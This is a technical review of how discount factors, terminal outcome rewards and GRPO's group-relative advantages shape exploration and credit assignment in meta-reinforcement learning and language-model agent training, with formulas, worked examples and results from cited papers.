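# Terminal Outcome Rewards and Group-Relative Advantages versus Discounted Returns in Meta-Reinforcement Learning

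## How meta-RL and language-model agent training score an agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and adjusting the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) does this over many tasks to produce an agent that can use the experience in its memory to adapt to a new task while its weights stay fixed. Developers now use RL to train language models as agents that write code, search the web and call other software. Like a meta-RL agent, such a model has to find out what its task is like while working on it.

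Classic meta-RL adds up the rewards an agent receives along the way, giving later ones less weight. Language-model training usually gives a single reward at the end of an attempt, without discounting it for delay, and compares the attempt with others at the same task. The scoring rule determines which consequences of an action can influence training, so it affects how far ahead the agent learns to look.

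### Policy, return and advantage

An agent chooses actions using its *policy*, a function with adjustable weights θ that takes the current state and gives a probability to each available action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the new state is the previous state with that token added to the end. When the agent calls a tool, the new state also includes the tool's output.

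The *return* from step t is the total of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here T is the last step, R is the reward at each step, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ), or 100 steps. At γ = 1, a reward keeps its full weight however late it arrives.

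Training tries to raise the expected return J. Most of the methods discussed here do so by following some version of the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\,\bigl(G_t - b(S_t)\bigr)\right]$$

The first factor is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action A more likely in state S. The bracketed term determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Subtracting the *baseline* b, a reference value, gives the *advantage*. Suppose an agent usually earns 10 and this time earns 11. Without a baseline, the update pushes up everything the agent did with a force of 11, and a run that earned 9 gets nearly as large a push. With a baseline of 10, the pushes are +1 and −1. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it reduces noise without changing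 the average direction of the update. This is because the action probabilities always sum to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out.

The baseline can come from a second network that learns to predict the return, as in meta-RL, or from the average score of other attempts, as in much of language-model training.

### RL²: a hidden task and a discounted trial

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used RL to optimise an agent's learning process. The procedure first draws a task from a distribution, such as one maze layout out of many, or one set of slot machines with its own payout rates. The agent is not told which task it faces. It then plays a fixed number of *episodes* on that task, each beginning from a fresh start state. The whole series is called a *trial*.

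The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from step to step. At every step it receives the new state of the environment, its own last action, the last reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The internal state resets only when a new trial begins with a new task, so the agent can use what it learned in one episode in the next. The *outer loop*, the training process that changes the network's weights, adjusts them to raise the expected discounted return of the whole trial.

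Because the outer loop scores the whole trial, a slow first episode spent mapping the maze can raise the total reward by making the second episode faster. If it scored each episode separately, that exploration would only reduce the reward. Duan and colleagues note that maximising this objective amounts to minimising cumulative regret, the reward lost over all steps while learning. They also point out that the outer loop is solving a partially observable problem, where the hidden part of the state is the task, and they trace the idea to Feldbaum's dual control theory of 1960.

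Their discount factor was 0.99 in all three sets of experiments, which covered slot machines (multi-armed bandits), small random decision problems, and a maze that the agent sees through a camera view. The maze gave a reward of +1 for reaching the target and penalties of 0.04 for every time step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. The penalties are *shaped rewards*, extra signals along the way that guide learning. Each training trial had two episodes of at most 250 steps.

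The step penalty was a large part of the score. In the small mazes, the trained agent's successful first episodes averaged 52.4 steps, so the penalties totaled about 2.1 before discounting, twice the reward for success. Successful second episodes averaged 39.1 steps, which reduced the penalties by about 0.5. The success rate rose only from 99.3% to 99.6%, so nearly all the benefit of memory was in speed, which the step penalty rewarded.

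On bandit problems, the method performed nearly as well as algorithms people had designed for them. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, it earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy that is optimal for discounted bandits with no end date. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it matched that strategy's score, so the network could evidently represent a better learner than the outer loop had found.

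*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), published the same year, used nearly the same design. It describes the goal as maximising the sum of observed rewards, without a discount, but its list of hyperparameters includes one. Wang and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.8 in two of their six experiments, a bandit with an informative arm and a bandit with drifting payouts, and tuned it in the other four. (What they call an episode is a trial in the terms above.) Classic meta-RL therefore had no standard γ, since effective horizons of 5 steps and 100 steps both appear in its founding papers.

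As a control, Wang and colleagues also removed the previous step's reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else. Performance on every bandit task dropped to chance. In these systems, the outer loop uses reward to change the weights, and the agent also uses it as evidence about the task.

### GRPO: a group of rollouts and one reward each

A *rollout* is one complete attempt by a language-model agent, from the prompt to the point of scoring. The older standard algorithm for training on rollouts, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a value network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the return at each token. DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value network, in 2024. *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced it, argues that a value network uses a lot of memory and computation, and that it is hard to train one to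 predict accurately at every token when only the last token earns a reward.

One GRPO step begins by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt, 64 of them in the case of *DeepSeekMath*. These are *sibling rollouts*. A scorer then gives each one a single reward. DeepSeek's first version used a learned reward model. For mathematics and code, later systems often use an automatic check that compares the answer with a known one or runs a set of tests, and pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is a *terminal outcome reward*. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

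$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The right side of the formula does not depend on the token position t, so every token of rollout i gets the same *group-relative advantage*, whether it was part of a decisive step or a detour. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a penalty keeps the model near a reference version of itself. The original objective averages over each rollout's tokens before averaging over the group, so a token in a long rollout has less weight than a token in a short one.

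If a group of eight rollouts tries to fix the same bug and two pass the tests, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433.

- Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73.
- Each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

The eight advantages sum to zero. A success that took 900 tokens and one that took 9,000 both get +1.73, and so does every token in them, including those the agent used to read the wrong file. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the prompt in that step. Such a group is called a *silent group*. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The formula in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training agents, corresponds to the sample standard deviation, with G − 1 in the denominator, and gives +1.62 for the same two successes.

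GRPO spread quickly after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained with it. In that paper's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with one parameter at its common default did considerably worse than GRPO.

### What developers disclose

Yang and colleagues find that nearly all frameworks for training language models with RL set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. Rollouts have finite length, so the sum of rewards stays finite without a discount. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the return from every token equals that reward, however long the rollout is. A smaller γ would discount the final reward more for longer answers, which Yang and colleagues describe as a largely untested way to control length.

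The formulas in reports on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) are consistent with the survey, even where they omit γ. If the first and last tokens of a rollout receive the same advantage from one final reward, the discount is 1 by construction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives such a rule for a model whose training included 24,667 coding tasks and 50,275 search tasks. The rule computes the advantage as the outcome reward minus the group mean, and omits the division by the standard deviation that appears in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

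Developers differ most on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its developers divide in the reasoning stage, which uses binary outcome rewards and groups of 32. They only subtract the mean in the agentic stage, which drew on more than 10,000 software environments along with terminal and search tasks. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) also starts from the mean-only rule, with a binary reward from tests, and keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures. The developers of *Rufus-Air* dropped the division because their rewards were noisy and dividing erases the difference between a large gap in reward and a small one. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) keeps the division, with a minimum value for the divisor in the training phase that rewards efficiency.

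"One reward at the end" also simplifies what these developers do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate length penalties for its different reasoning modes, so the reward penalizes long rollouts while γ stays at 1. The released V4 model got its final weights from distillation rather than GRPO. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, then trained a single student to match their token probabilities on text the student had written. Outcome rewards therefore influenced the student indirectly, through the specialists. Zhipu AI also ended GLM-5's training with distillation of this kind, using the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers.

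The V4 report describes its GRPO hyperparameters only as close to those of earlier work, and DeepSeek's earlier reports differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation. V4 probably only subtracts the mean, since it adapts the V3.2 pipeline. Less is known about closed models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) notes that OpenAI released no details of how it trained its o1 models, which first established that large-scale RL improves long reasoning. There is strong evidence that γ = 1 is standard practice for open-weight models and public training software. The leading closed models plausibly use it too, but that is an inference.

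### The two schemes side by side

The parts of an RL² trial have counterparts in a language-model rollout. The hidden task corresponds to whatever the prompt leaves out, such as where the bug is and how the repository behaves. The recurrent state corresponds to the context window, the text that the model can still read. As with the recurrent state, designers choose how much of this text to keep. DeepSeek-V3.2 discards the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives, while DeepSeek-V4 keeps all of it in conversations that involve tools. An agent that runs the tests, reads the failure and tries again goes through something like several episodes within one trial, except that its file edits remain between attempts.

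The counterpart of a trial is a single rollout, not a group of siblings. Eight sibling rollouts on one prompt resemble eight episodes on one task, but no memory passes between siblings because each starts from the bare prompt.

| | RL², maze experiment | GRPO with an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden task | Maze layout and position of the target | What the prompt leaves out, such as the cause of a bug |
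| Memory | Recurrent state, lasting through a trial | Context window, lasting through a rollout |
| Unit of scoring | A trial of two episodes | One rollout |
| Arrival of reward | −0.04 at each step, −0.001 per wall hit, +1 at the target | Once, at the end, usually 1 or 0 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 1 |
| Reference value | Prediction of a learned baseline network | Mean reward of the siblings |
| Further scaling | None specific to the task | Division by the group's standard deviation, in some recipes |
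| Does the agent read its reward? | Yes, at the next step | No |

The columns differ in how the return discounts time, when reward arrives, and how the algorithm normalises it. These design choices usually occur together, but each can be changed separately. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that scores each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards still to come. This changes when reward arrives but keeps γ at 1 and the group comparison. Between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek changed the normaliser but kept the outcome reward. PPO can combine a terminal reward with a learned baseline. A developer could also set γ to 0.99 in an otherwise ordinary GRPO run, though Yang and colleagues find that almost nobody does. A difference in behaviour between a meta-RL agent and a language-model agent is weak evidence about discounting, because the timing of reward and the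 normaliser usually differ too.

The trained model can be thought of as an *in-context learner*, a system that adapts within one context while its weights stay fixed. It does not receive the advantage as an input, because the optimiser computes the advantage after all the sibling rollouts have finished. A successful rollout gets +1.73 if one of its seven siblings also succeeded and +0.38 if six of them did, even if its text is identical in both cases. During a rollout, the learner can use error messages, test results and tool outputs, but the comparison with siblings can affect it only through the weights, in rollouts after the update. The agent in RL² does not receive the baseline either, but it does receive the raw reward as an input at every step, and the control experiment by Wang and colleagues showed how much their agents depended on that input.

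## What discounting does to an agent that learns as it acts

An agent that does not know its task has to explore to learn what it is. Exploration gives up immediate reward for later reward, so a training rule that discounts later rewards gives the agent less reason to explore. The size of the effect depends on the discount factor γ and on what counts as one step.

### Time preference, or a chance that the task ends

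If γ is read as a time preference, γ = 0.99 means that a reward of 1 due in 100 steps is worth 0.37 now. It can also describe the risk that the task ends early. Suppose an agent's objective is the undiscounted sum of its rewards, but the task ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. The agent receives a reward k steps away only if the task lasts that long, which has probability γ^k, so the expected sum equals the discounted return. The task lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is called the effective horizon. Rewards beyond this horizon still carry about 37% of the total weight, and at γ = 0.99 those beyond step 300 carry about 5%.

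Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, built the second reading into their environments. After each episode, they replaced the task with probability 1/n, so at n = 30 a task lasted 30 episodes on average. They also applied a discount of 0.9 between episodes, so a reward one episode away counted for 0.9 × 29/30, or 0.87, of its value. Together, these cut the effective horizon to about 8 episodes.

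Duan and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their bandit experiments, although trials had a fixed length and so carried no risk of ending early. With 500 pulls, the last pull had about 0.7% of the weight of the first, and the first 100 pulls had 64% of the total weight. With 10 pulls, the last still had 91% of the weight of the first. The published scores, however, are undiscounted totals that count every pull equally.

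### When a test is worth its cost

A slot machine with two arms shows how γ changes the value of exploring. The first arm is known to pay q on every pull. The second pays either 1 on every pull, with probability p, or 0 on every pull, and one pull reveals which.

Testing costs q − p on the first pull, on average. With probability p the test reveals an arm that pays 1, and the agent then earns 1 − q more on every later pull. If the arm turns out to pay 0, the agent goes back to the known one and loses nothing further. The later pulls have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). The test is therefore worthwhile when

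$$p\,(1-q)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > q - p, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{q\,(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma q}$$

An agent that sums its undiscounted rewards over N pulls makes the same calculation, except that the later pulls have a total weight of N − 1. Setting γ = 1 − 1/N makes γ/(1−γ) equal to N − 1, so the two agents have the same threshold on their first pull.

| Discount factor γ | Undiscounted pulls N with the same threshold | Lowest p worth testing when q = 0.5 |
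|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

An agent with γ = 0 tests the unknown arm only if it already looks better than the known one. An arm with a 5% chance of being good is not worth pulling at γ = 0.8, the value Wang and colleagues used in two of their experiments, but it clearly is at γ = 0.99.

Only the total weight of the later pulls matters for this decision, so the same reasoning covers a trial that has both a discount and a fixed end. At γ = 0.99, the first decision in a 500-pull trial justifies as much exploration as the first decision in an undiscounted trial of about 99 pulls. For a 10-pull trial, the equivalent is 9.6 pulls. The discount therefore hardly mattered in the shorter bandits of Duan and colleagues, but it removed most of the weight on later pulls in the longest ones. Their agent also fell furthest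 behind the Gittins index in the longest trials, but that is weak evidence about γ, because longer trials are harder to train on for other reasons.

The match between γ and N holds only for the first pull. In a trial of fixed length, information becomes less valuable as fewer pulls remain. The threshold in the example is 0.09 with 10 pulls left, 0.33 with 2 left, and 0.5 on the last pull. If the trial instead has a constant chance of ending after each pull, the expected number of remaining pulls stays the same, and so does the threshold. Agents trained on trials of fixed length can learn to count pulls, and should stop exploring near the end whatever their γ.

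The example also makes exploration easy, because the agent learns what it needs from one pull. When payouts are noisy, it needs many pulls to learn the same thing, so a short horizon rules out more tests that would otherwise be worthwhile.

### Tokens, turns and episodes

The effect of a discount factor depends on whether it applies per token or per turn, where a turn is one message or tool call by the agent. At 0.99 per token, a reward 10,000 tokens away has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. At 0.99 per turn, a reward 50 turns away keeps about 60% of its weight, and those 50 turns could easily contain the same 10,000 tokens. A per-token discount factor would have to be about 0.99995 to keep the same 60%.

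The unit of a discount also determines which kinds of exploration it penalizes. A discount per token penalizes long reasoning but barely affects a short command that runs a slow test suite. A discount per turn penalizes that command as much as any other turn, regardless of how long the agent reasons before sending it. A discount between episodes penalizes neither and affects only what one attempt contributes to the next. Published values of γ are comparable only after conversion to the same unit, and even then only for tasks of similar length. With a γ of 0.999 per token, a reward loses 18% of its value after 200 tokens and practically all of it after 20,000.

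### Exploration with no weight on later episodes

The two-arm formula predicts that an agent that gives no weight to future rewards will make few tests. Rentschler and Roberts tried this on a language model by setting the discount between episodes to 0. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to predict the value of each possible next action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted value. The training data came from uniformly random actions, so they did not depend on how well the agent explored.

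Rentschler and Roberts use a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and an agent that knows the task scores 1. With the usual discount of 0.9 between episodes, their model scored 0.704 on a bandit with three arms, while Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.614. They saw no appreciable drop when they lowered the discount to 0, though they give no score for that run. Limiting the model's memory to a context of 32 tokens lowered the score far more, to −0.052, about the same as random play.

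The result was different in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find, where reaching the goal at step t paid 1/t. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 when the discount factor between episodes was set to 0. The 95% confidence intervals (±0.074 and ±0.089) do not overlap.

Rentschler and Roberts explain the bandit result by what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Real Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible payouts for each arm, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tested. A network trained to predict the average payout has no such ranges, but its predictions vary in an almost random way with the details of a long context. Rentschler and Roberts propose that this variation takes the place of the random draws. As evidence, they report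 that when the agent was run repeatedly on the same bandit, its choices differed a lot between runs at first and agreed more as data accumulated. They argue that the variation is a poorer substitute for real uncertainty in Frozen Lake, where the value of an action depends on events much further ahead. They describe the mechanism as empirical and not theoretically established.

A simpler explanation would account for much of the bandit result. If all arms look alike at the start, an agent that maximizes only its next reward will still explore without foresight, because it switches to an untried arm once the arms it has tried seem worse than an untried one. In the bandit experiments of Duan and colleagues, a purely greedy rule earned 6.6 with 5 arms and 10 pulls, the same as the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 402.8, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. A three-arm bandit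 that lasts 30 pulls on average is near the easy end of that range.

The differences between runs are not strong evidence for pseudo-Thompson sampling either. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the agent's context with randomly generated episodes, which varied between runs. A greedy agent that starts from different evidence will pick different arms, and its choices will converge as the evidence grows.

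In Frozen Lake, the agent that gave no weight to later episodes still had a reason to look for the goal, because finding it earned reward in the same episode. Once it knew a long route, it had no reason to look for a shorter one, because the search takes time now and helps only in later episodes. According to the formula, a low γ should remove this kind of exploration, and the score fell accordingly. A discount factor of zero between episodes therefore removes the incentive to explore for the sake of later episodes, but an agent can still pick up useful information as a side effect of pursuing reward in the current one.

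### Discounting a single reward at the end

In a bandit, a discount sets how much an immediate reward counts relative to later ones. When a rollout's only reward comes at the end, a discount just makes a success worth less the longer it took. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* for a checker that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

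Let p(π) be the probability that policy π succeeds, and L(π) the average length of its successful rollouts. If τ is the step at which a rollout ends, then for γ close to 1

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\}\right] \approx p(\pi)\Bigl(1-(1-\gamma)\,(L(\pi)-1)\Bigr)$$

The error in this approximation is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)², where H is the maximum length. As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero, so any difference in success rate eventually outweighs any difference in length. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy, which is one that is optimal at every γ sufficiently close to 1, has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful rollouts.

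If γ is too low, this order no longer holds. In one of their examples, one policy always succeeds in three or four steps, and another takes only two steps but succeeds with probability p. If p is 0.9 and the reliable policy takes three steps half of the time, the quick policy has the higher discounted return for every γ below about 0.93. The theorem guarantees a safe range of γ for a finite set of policies, but the range depends on the task and on what the model can do. The approximation gives little practical help in finding this range, because for rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens, the error bound falls below 0.01 only when 1 − γ is under 0.00007. The bound is a worst case, so values of γ further from 1 may work well.

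When γ is below 1, each token an agent spends gathering information before it acts reduces the discounted value of a later success. Suppose an agent fixes a bug 60% of the time, and could first spend 500 more tokens reading the test files. At γ = 1, any improvement in its success rate makes the reading worthwhile. At 0.9999 per token, the rate has to rise above 63%. At 0.999 it has to rise above 98.9%, and at 0.99 even certain success would not be enough.

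Discounting penalizes length only in successful rollouts, since a failed rollout earns 0 whatever its length. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting in this setting, and suggest that several published length penalties have the same effect when γ is near 1. However, a per-step penalty, such as the 0.04 in the RL² maze, also lowers the return of failed attempts.

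They then tested the idea with GRPO. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens between the tags that mark the model's reasoning, and did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, dropped by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out the tags that the checker needed, or cut zeros from long numbers.

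| Test set and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Olympiad problems, Phi-4 | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Olympiad problems, Qwen2.5 14B | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

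In the first four rows, which average three training runs with ten evaluations each, responses became 13% to 22% shorter with almost the same accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues trained with several values of γ, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest responses. This selection did not guarantee that accuracy would hold on test problems, as it did. The results show that a good γ existed for each model, but not that any given γ will preserve accuracy. In a separate series of runs with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ made responses shorter and eventually reduced accuracy as well.

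Discounted training also had favourable conditions. Because it produces shorter rollouts, Ayoub and colleagues gave it more of them where necessary, so that both methods learned from a similar number of tokens. They also kept the model close to a regularly updated copy of itself, since a model pushed to be brief can collapse into stopping early. All of these tasks are mathematics problems, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. An agent in an unfamiliar code base needs to look things up, and it is still unknown how much of that a discount would remove.

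### A lower discount factor and abandoned approaches

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) lowered γ for a similar reward and got much worse results. They used PPO to train a Llama 3.1 8B model already fine-tuned on long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The reward depended on the answer's correctness and length, and a separate penalty discouraged repetition. The reward and the penalty had separate per-token discounts.

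| Discount on the correctness reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% |
| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% |

Every trained model in this table had a discount of 0.99 on the repetition penalty. When the correctness reward also had a discount of 0.99, training made the model worse than it was at the start. The model also switched approach more often, which Yeo and colleagues measured by counting the word "alternatively". In a typical extract, the model is working on an equation that applies a quadratic function twice. It considers the function's fixed points, then whether the function is invertible, then the roots of the full equation, and drops each idea within a sentence or two.

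They call this short-term thinking. In their explanation, only the tokens shortly before the correct answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the earlier steps that had made the answer possible. A discount factor of 0.99 per token is consistent with this, because it gives an effective horizon of 100 tokens, far shorter than a long solution.

The repetition penalty worked better with some discount. With γ = 1 on correctness, MATH-500 accuracy was 55.7% when the penalty had no discount and 58.0% when its discount factor was 0.999. The repeated tokens are themselves the problem, so the penalty is more useful when it stays close to them, whereas a correct answer can depend on a choice made thousands of tokens earlier.

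*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats a model's successive attempts at a problem as episodes of a meta-RL trial, as in RL², where the hidden task is defined by which answers the checker will accept. A failed attempt can then be useful because it rules out answers. If credit reaches back only 100 tokens, training cannot reward an attempt for the information it provided to a later one.

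These results come from one model, and counting "alternatively" is a rough measure of how soon it gives up. The reward also penalised wrong answers. Discounting reduces the effect of later penalties, which favours delaying the end of an attempt when the model is likely to fail, so the penalty could account for part of the change in behaviour. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, because it grew with each reduction in γ on all three test sets.

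### Is the discount part of the objective?

Ayoub and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues both use a discount γ, but their updates differ. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for every token of a correct rollout by the same factor, γ^K, which makes a long success worth less as a whole. Yeo and colleagues use a factor that shrinks with a token's distance from the end, which reduces the credit given to the beginning of a long success. At γ = 0.99, this factor is close to 1 for the final tokens, 0.37 for a token 100 places earlier, and 0.00004 for a token 1,000 places earlier.

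The mathematics of the discounted objective says which one follows its gradient:

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\,Q_\gamma(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

Here Q is the expected discounted return after taking action A in state S, so it already discounts for the time between the action and the reward. The outer factor γ^t also discounts for the time between the start and the action. With one reward at the end, the product of the two discounts is the same for every token, as it is in the method of Ayoub and colleagues before GRPO's group comparison. Most implementations of policy gradient methods leave out γ^t.

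Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened formula, which omits γ^t, is not in general the gradient of any objective. Their proof uses a problem with two decisions, each controlled by its own parameter, and a reward that arrives only if the agent gets both right. In a gradient, the effect of the second parameter on the first component must equal the effect of the first parameter on the second component. Without γ^t, these two effects differ by a factor of γ, so the update is not the gradient of any function unless γ = 1.

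Nota and Thomas also built a case in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent must use the same probabilities in every state, and γ is 0. One action gives +1 at the first step, then −2, and leads to +100. The other gives −1, then +2, and leads to −100. The first action has a higher first reward and a much higher total. But the update adds up the immediate rewards in each state separately, so the 4-point difference at the second step outweighs the 2-point difference at the first. The policy converges on the second action, for a total of −99. They write that long tasks can produce similar failures at γ = 0.99 or higher.

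Nota and Thomas checked eight widely used algorithms, including PPO and TRPO, which Duan and colleagues used. All eight leave out the outer factor, and only one of the eight original papers points this out. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas narrowed their claim. Their proof covers the plain update under the current policy, and does not automatically extend to a complete algorithm such as PPO, which adds clipping and reuses its data.

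One objection to the discussion so far is that, if the update does not follow the discounted objective, γ may not define what the agent is supposed to value. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) take this position explicitly in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward and use γ to reduce variance. An action's effect on rewards far in the future is hard to separate from the effects of everything that happens in between. Giving those rewards less weight makes the estimate less noisy but introduces bias.

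Besides the discount factor γ, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) has a parameter λ, which controls how much the estimate relies on a value network instead of the rewards that actually follow. Lowering λ biases the estimate only if the value network is inaccurate, but lowering γ biases it even if the network is perfect, because it amounts to ignoring effects that come much more than 1/(1−γ) steps after an action.

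Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, found that the bias can be worth accepting. They trained simulated robots with PPO, measured the undiscounted total reward, and varied only the discount used by the value network. The best discount was always below 1. Discounting reduced noise, but that was apparently not the only reason it helped. When they gave the value network extra samples of what could happen next, performance stayed about the same at γ = 0.99 but dropped sharply in four of six tasks at γ = 1. They conclude that undiscounted values are harder for a network to generalize to new states.

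A separate test made the discounted return the real goal and reversed the sign of the reward partway through each episode. The update with γ^t did better in this test. A meta-RL agent's situation is somewhat similar, since the right behaviour changes from exploring to exploiting during a trial.

The common update also has a theoretical defence. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that the update equals the undiscounted gradient plus an error whose size is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If training raises γ towards 1 quickly enough as the learning rate falls, the method has the usual convergence guarantees for the undiscounted total. But the constant grows with the number of possible states. In a language model every sequence of tokens is a state, so the bound is far too loose to show that a particular γ is harmless.

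The objection is right about intentions. RL² states a discounted objective but reports undiscounted totals, and two of its authors, John Schulman and Pieter Abbeel, had also worked on GAE. The team may well have chosen a discount factor of 0.99 because it made training stable. Still, a trained agent's behaviour comes from the updates it received, and the common update scores every action by its discounted consequences, whatever the developer intended.

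Nota and Thomas give an example with γ = 0.5 where an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 2. The delayed reward is worth only 0.5 after discounting, so the update trains the agent to take the smaller one. That policy maximizes the discounted return but gives the lowest total reward. If each state had its own parameters, leaving out γ^t would change only how strongly training adjusts each decision, and the two-arm threshold would apply unchanged at every pull. Neural networks share parameters between states, so this isn't guaranteed, but we should still expect the agent to be short-sighted.

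If Duan and colleagues' software left out γ^t, as standard implementations of TRPO do, the last pull in the 500-pull bandits influenced training as much as the first. Each decision was scored mostly on the next 100 pulls or so, wherever in the trial it came.

Language-model developers have fewer reasons to accept this bias. GRPO has no value network that could benefit from an easier target, and with a single reward at the end, there is no stream of later rewards whose noise a discount could reduce. This may partly explain why γ = 1 became the norm.

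PPO does have a value network, and in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) recommend using λ instead of γ to influence its response length. They argue that PPO with γ = 1 and λ below 1 already favours shorter responses when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. To test the claim about negative rewards, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a constant reward of −0.5 on four olympiad problems that it always failed. Its responses grew longer as the training loss fell. Their argument concerns the average loss per token, which is less direct than a result about the gradient, and they tested only four problems. But if they are right, response length can change substantially without discounting, so a model's short responses are poor evidence about the γ used to train it.

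## What changes when only the final outcome is rewarded

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The developer separately chooses whether to reward the agent at every step or only at the end. Even when γ is 1, so that future rewards aren't discounted, this choice should change how the agent explores, because only an agent rewarded at every step loses reward while it explores.

### Cumulative and simple regret

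Research on bandits has a measure for each kind of scoring. Let μ* be the average payout of the best arm. *Cumulative regret* adds up how far the agent fell short of it on each of n pulls, where I_t is the arm it chose on pull t:

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right)$$

*Simple regret* ignores the pulls and counts only the shortfall of the arm J_n that the agent recommends at the end:

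$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$$

Duan and colleagues note that RL²'s objective corresponds to cumulative pseudo-regret, which averages out the luck of each pull. The match is exact at γ = 1, because expected total reward and pseudo-regret add up to nμ*, which the agent cannot change. A terminal reward depends only on the final result, so its closest counterpart is simple regret.

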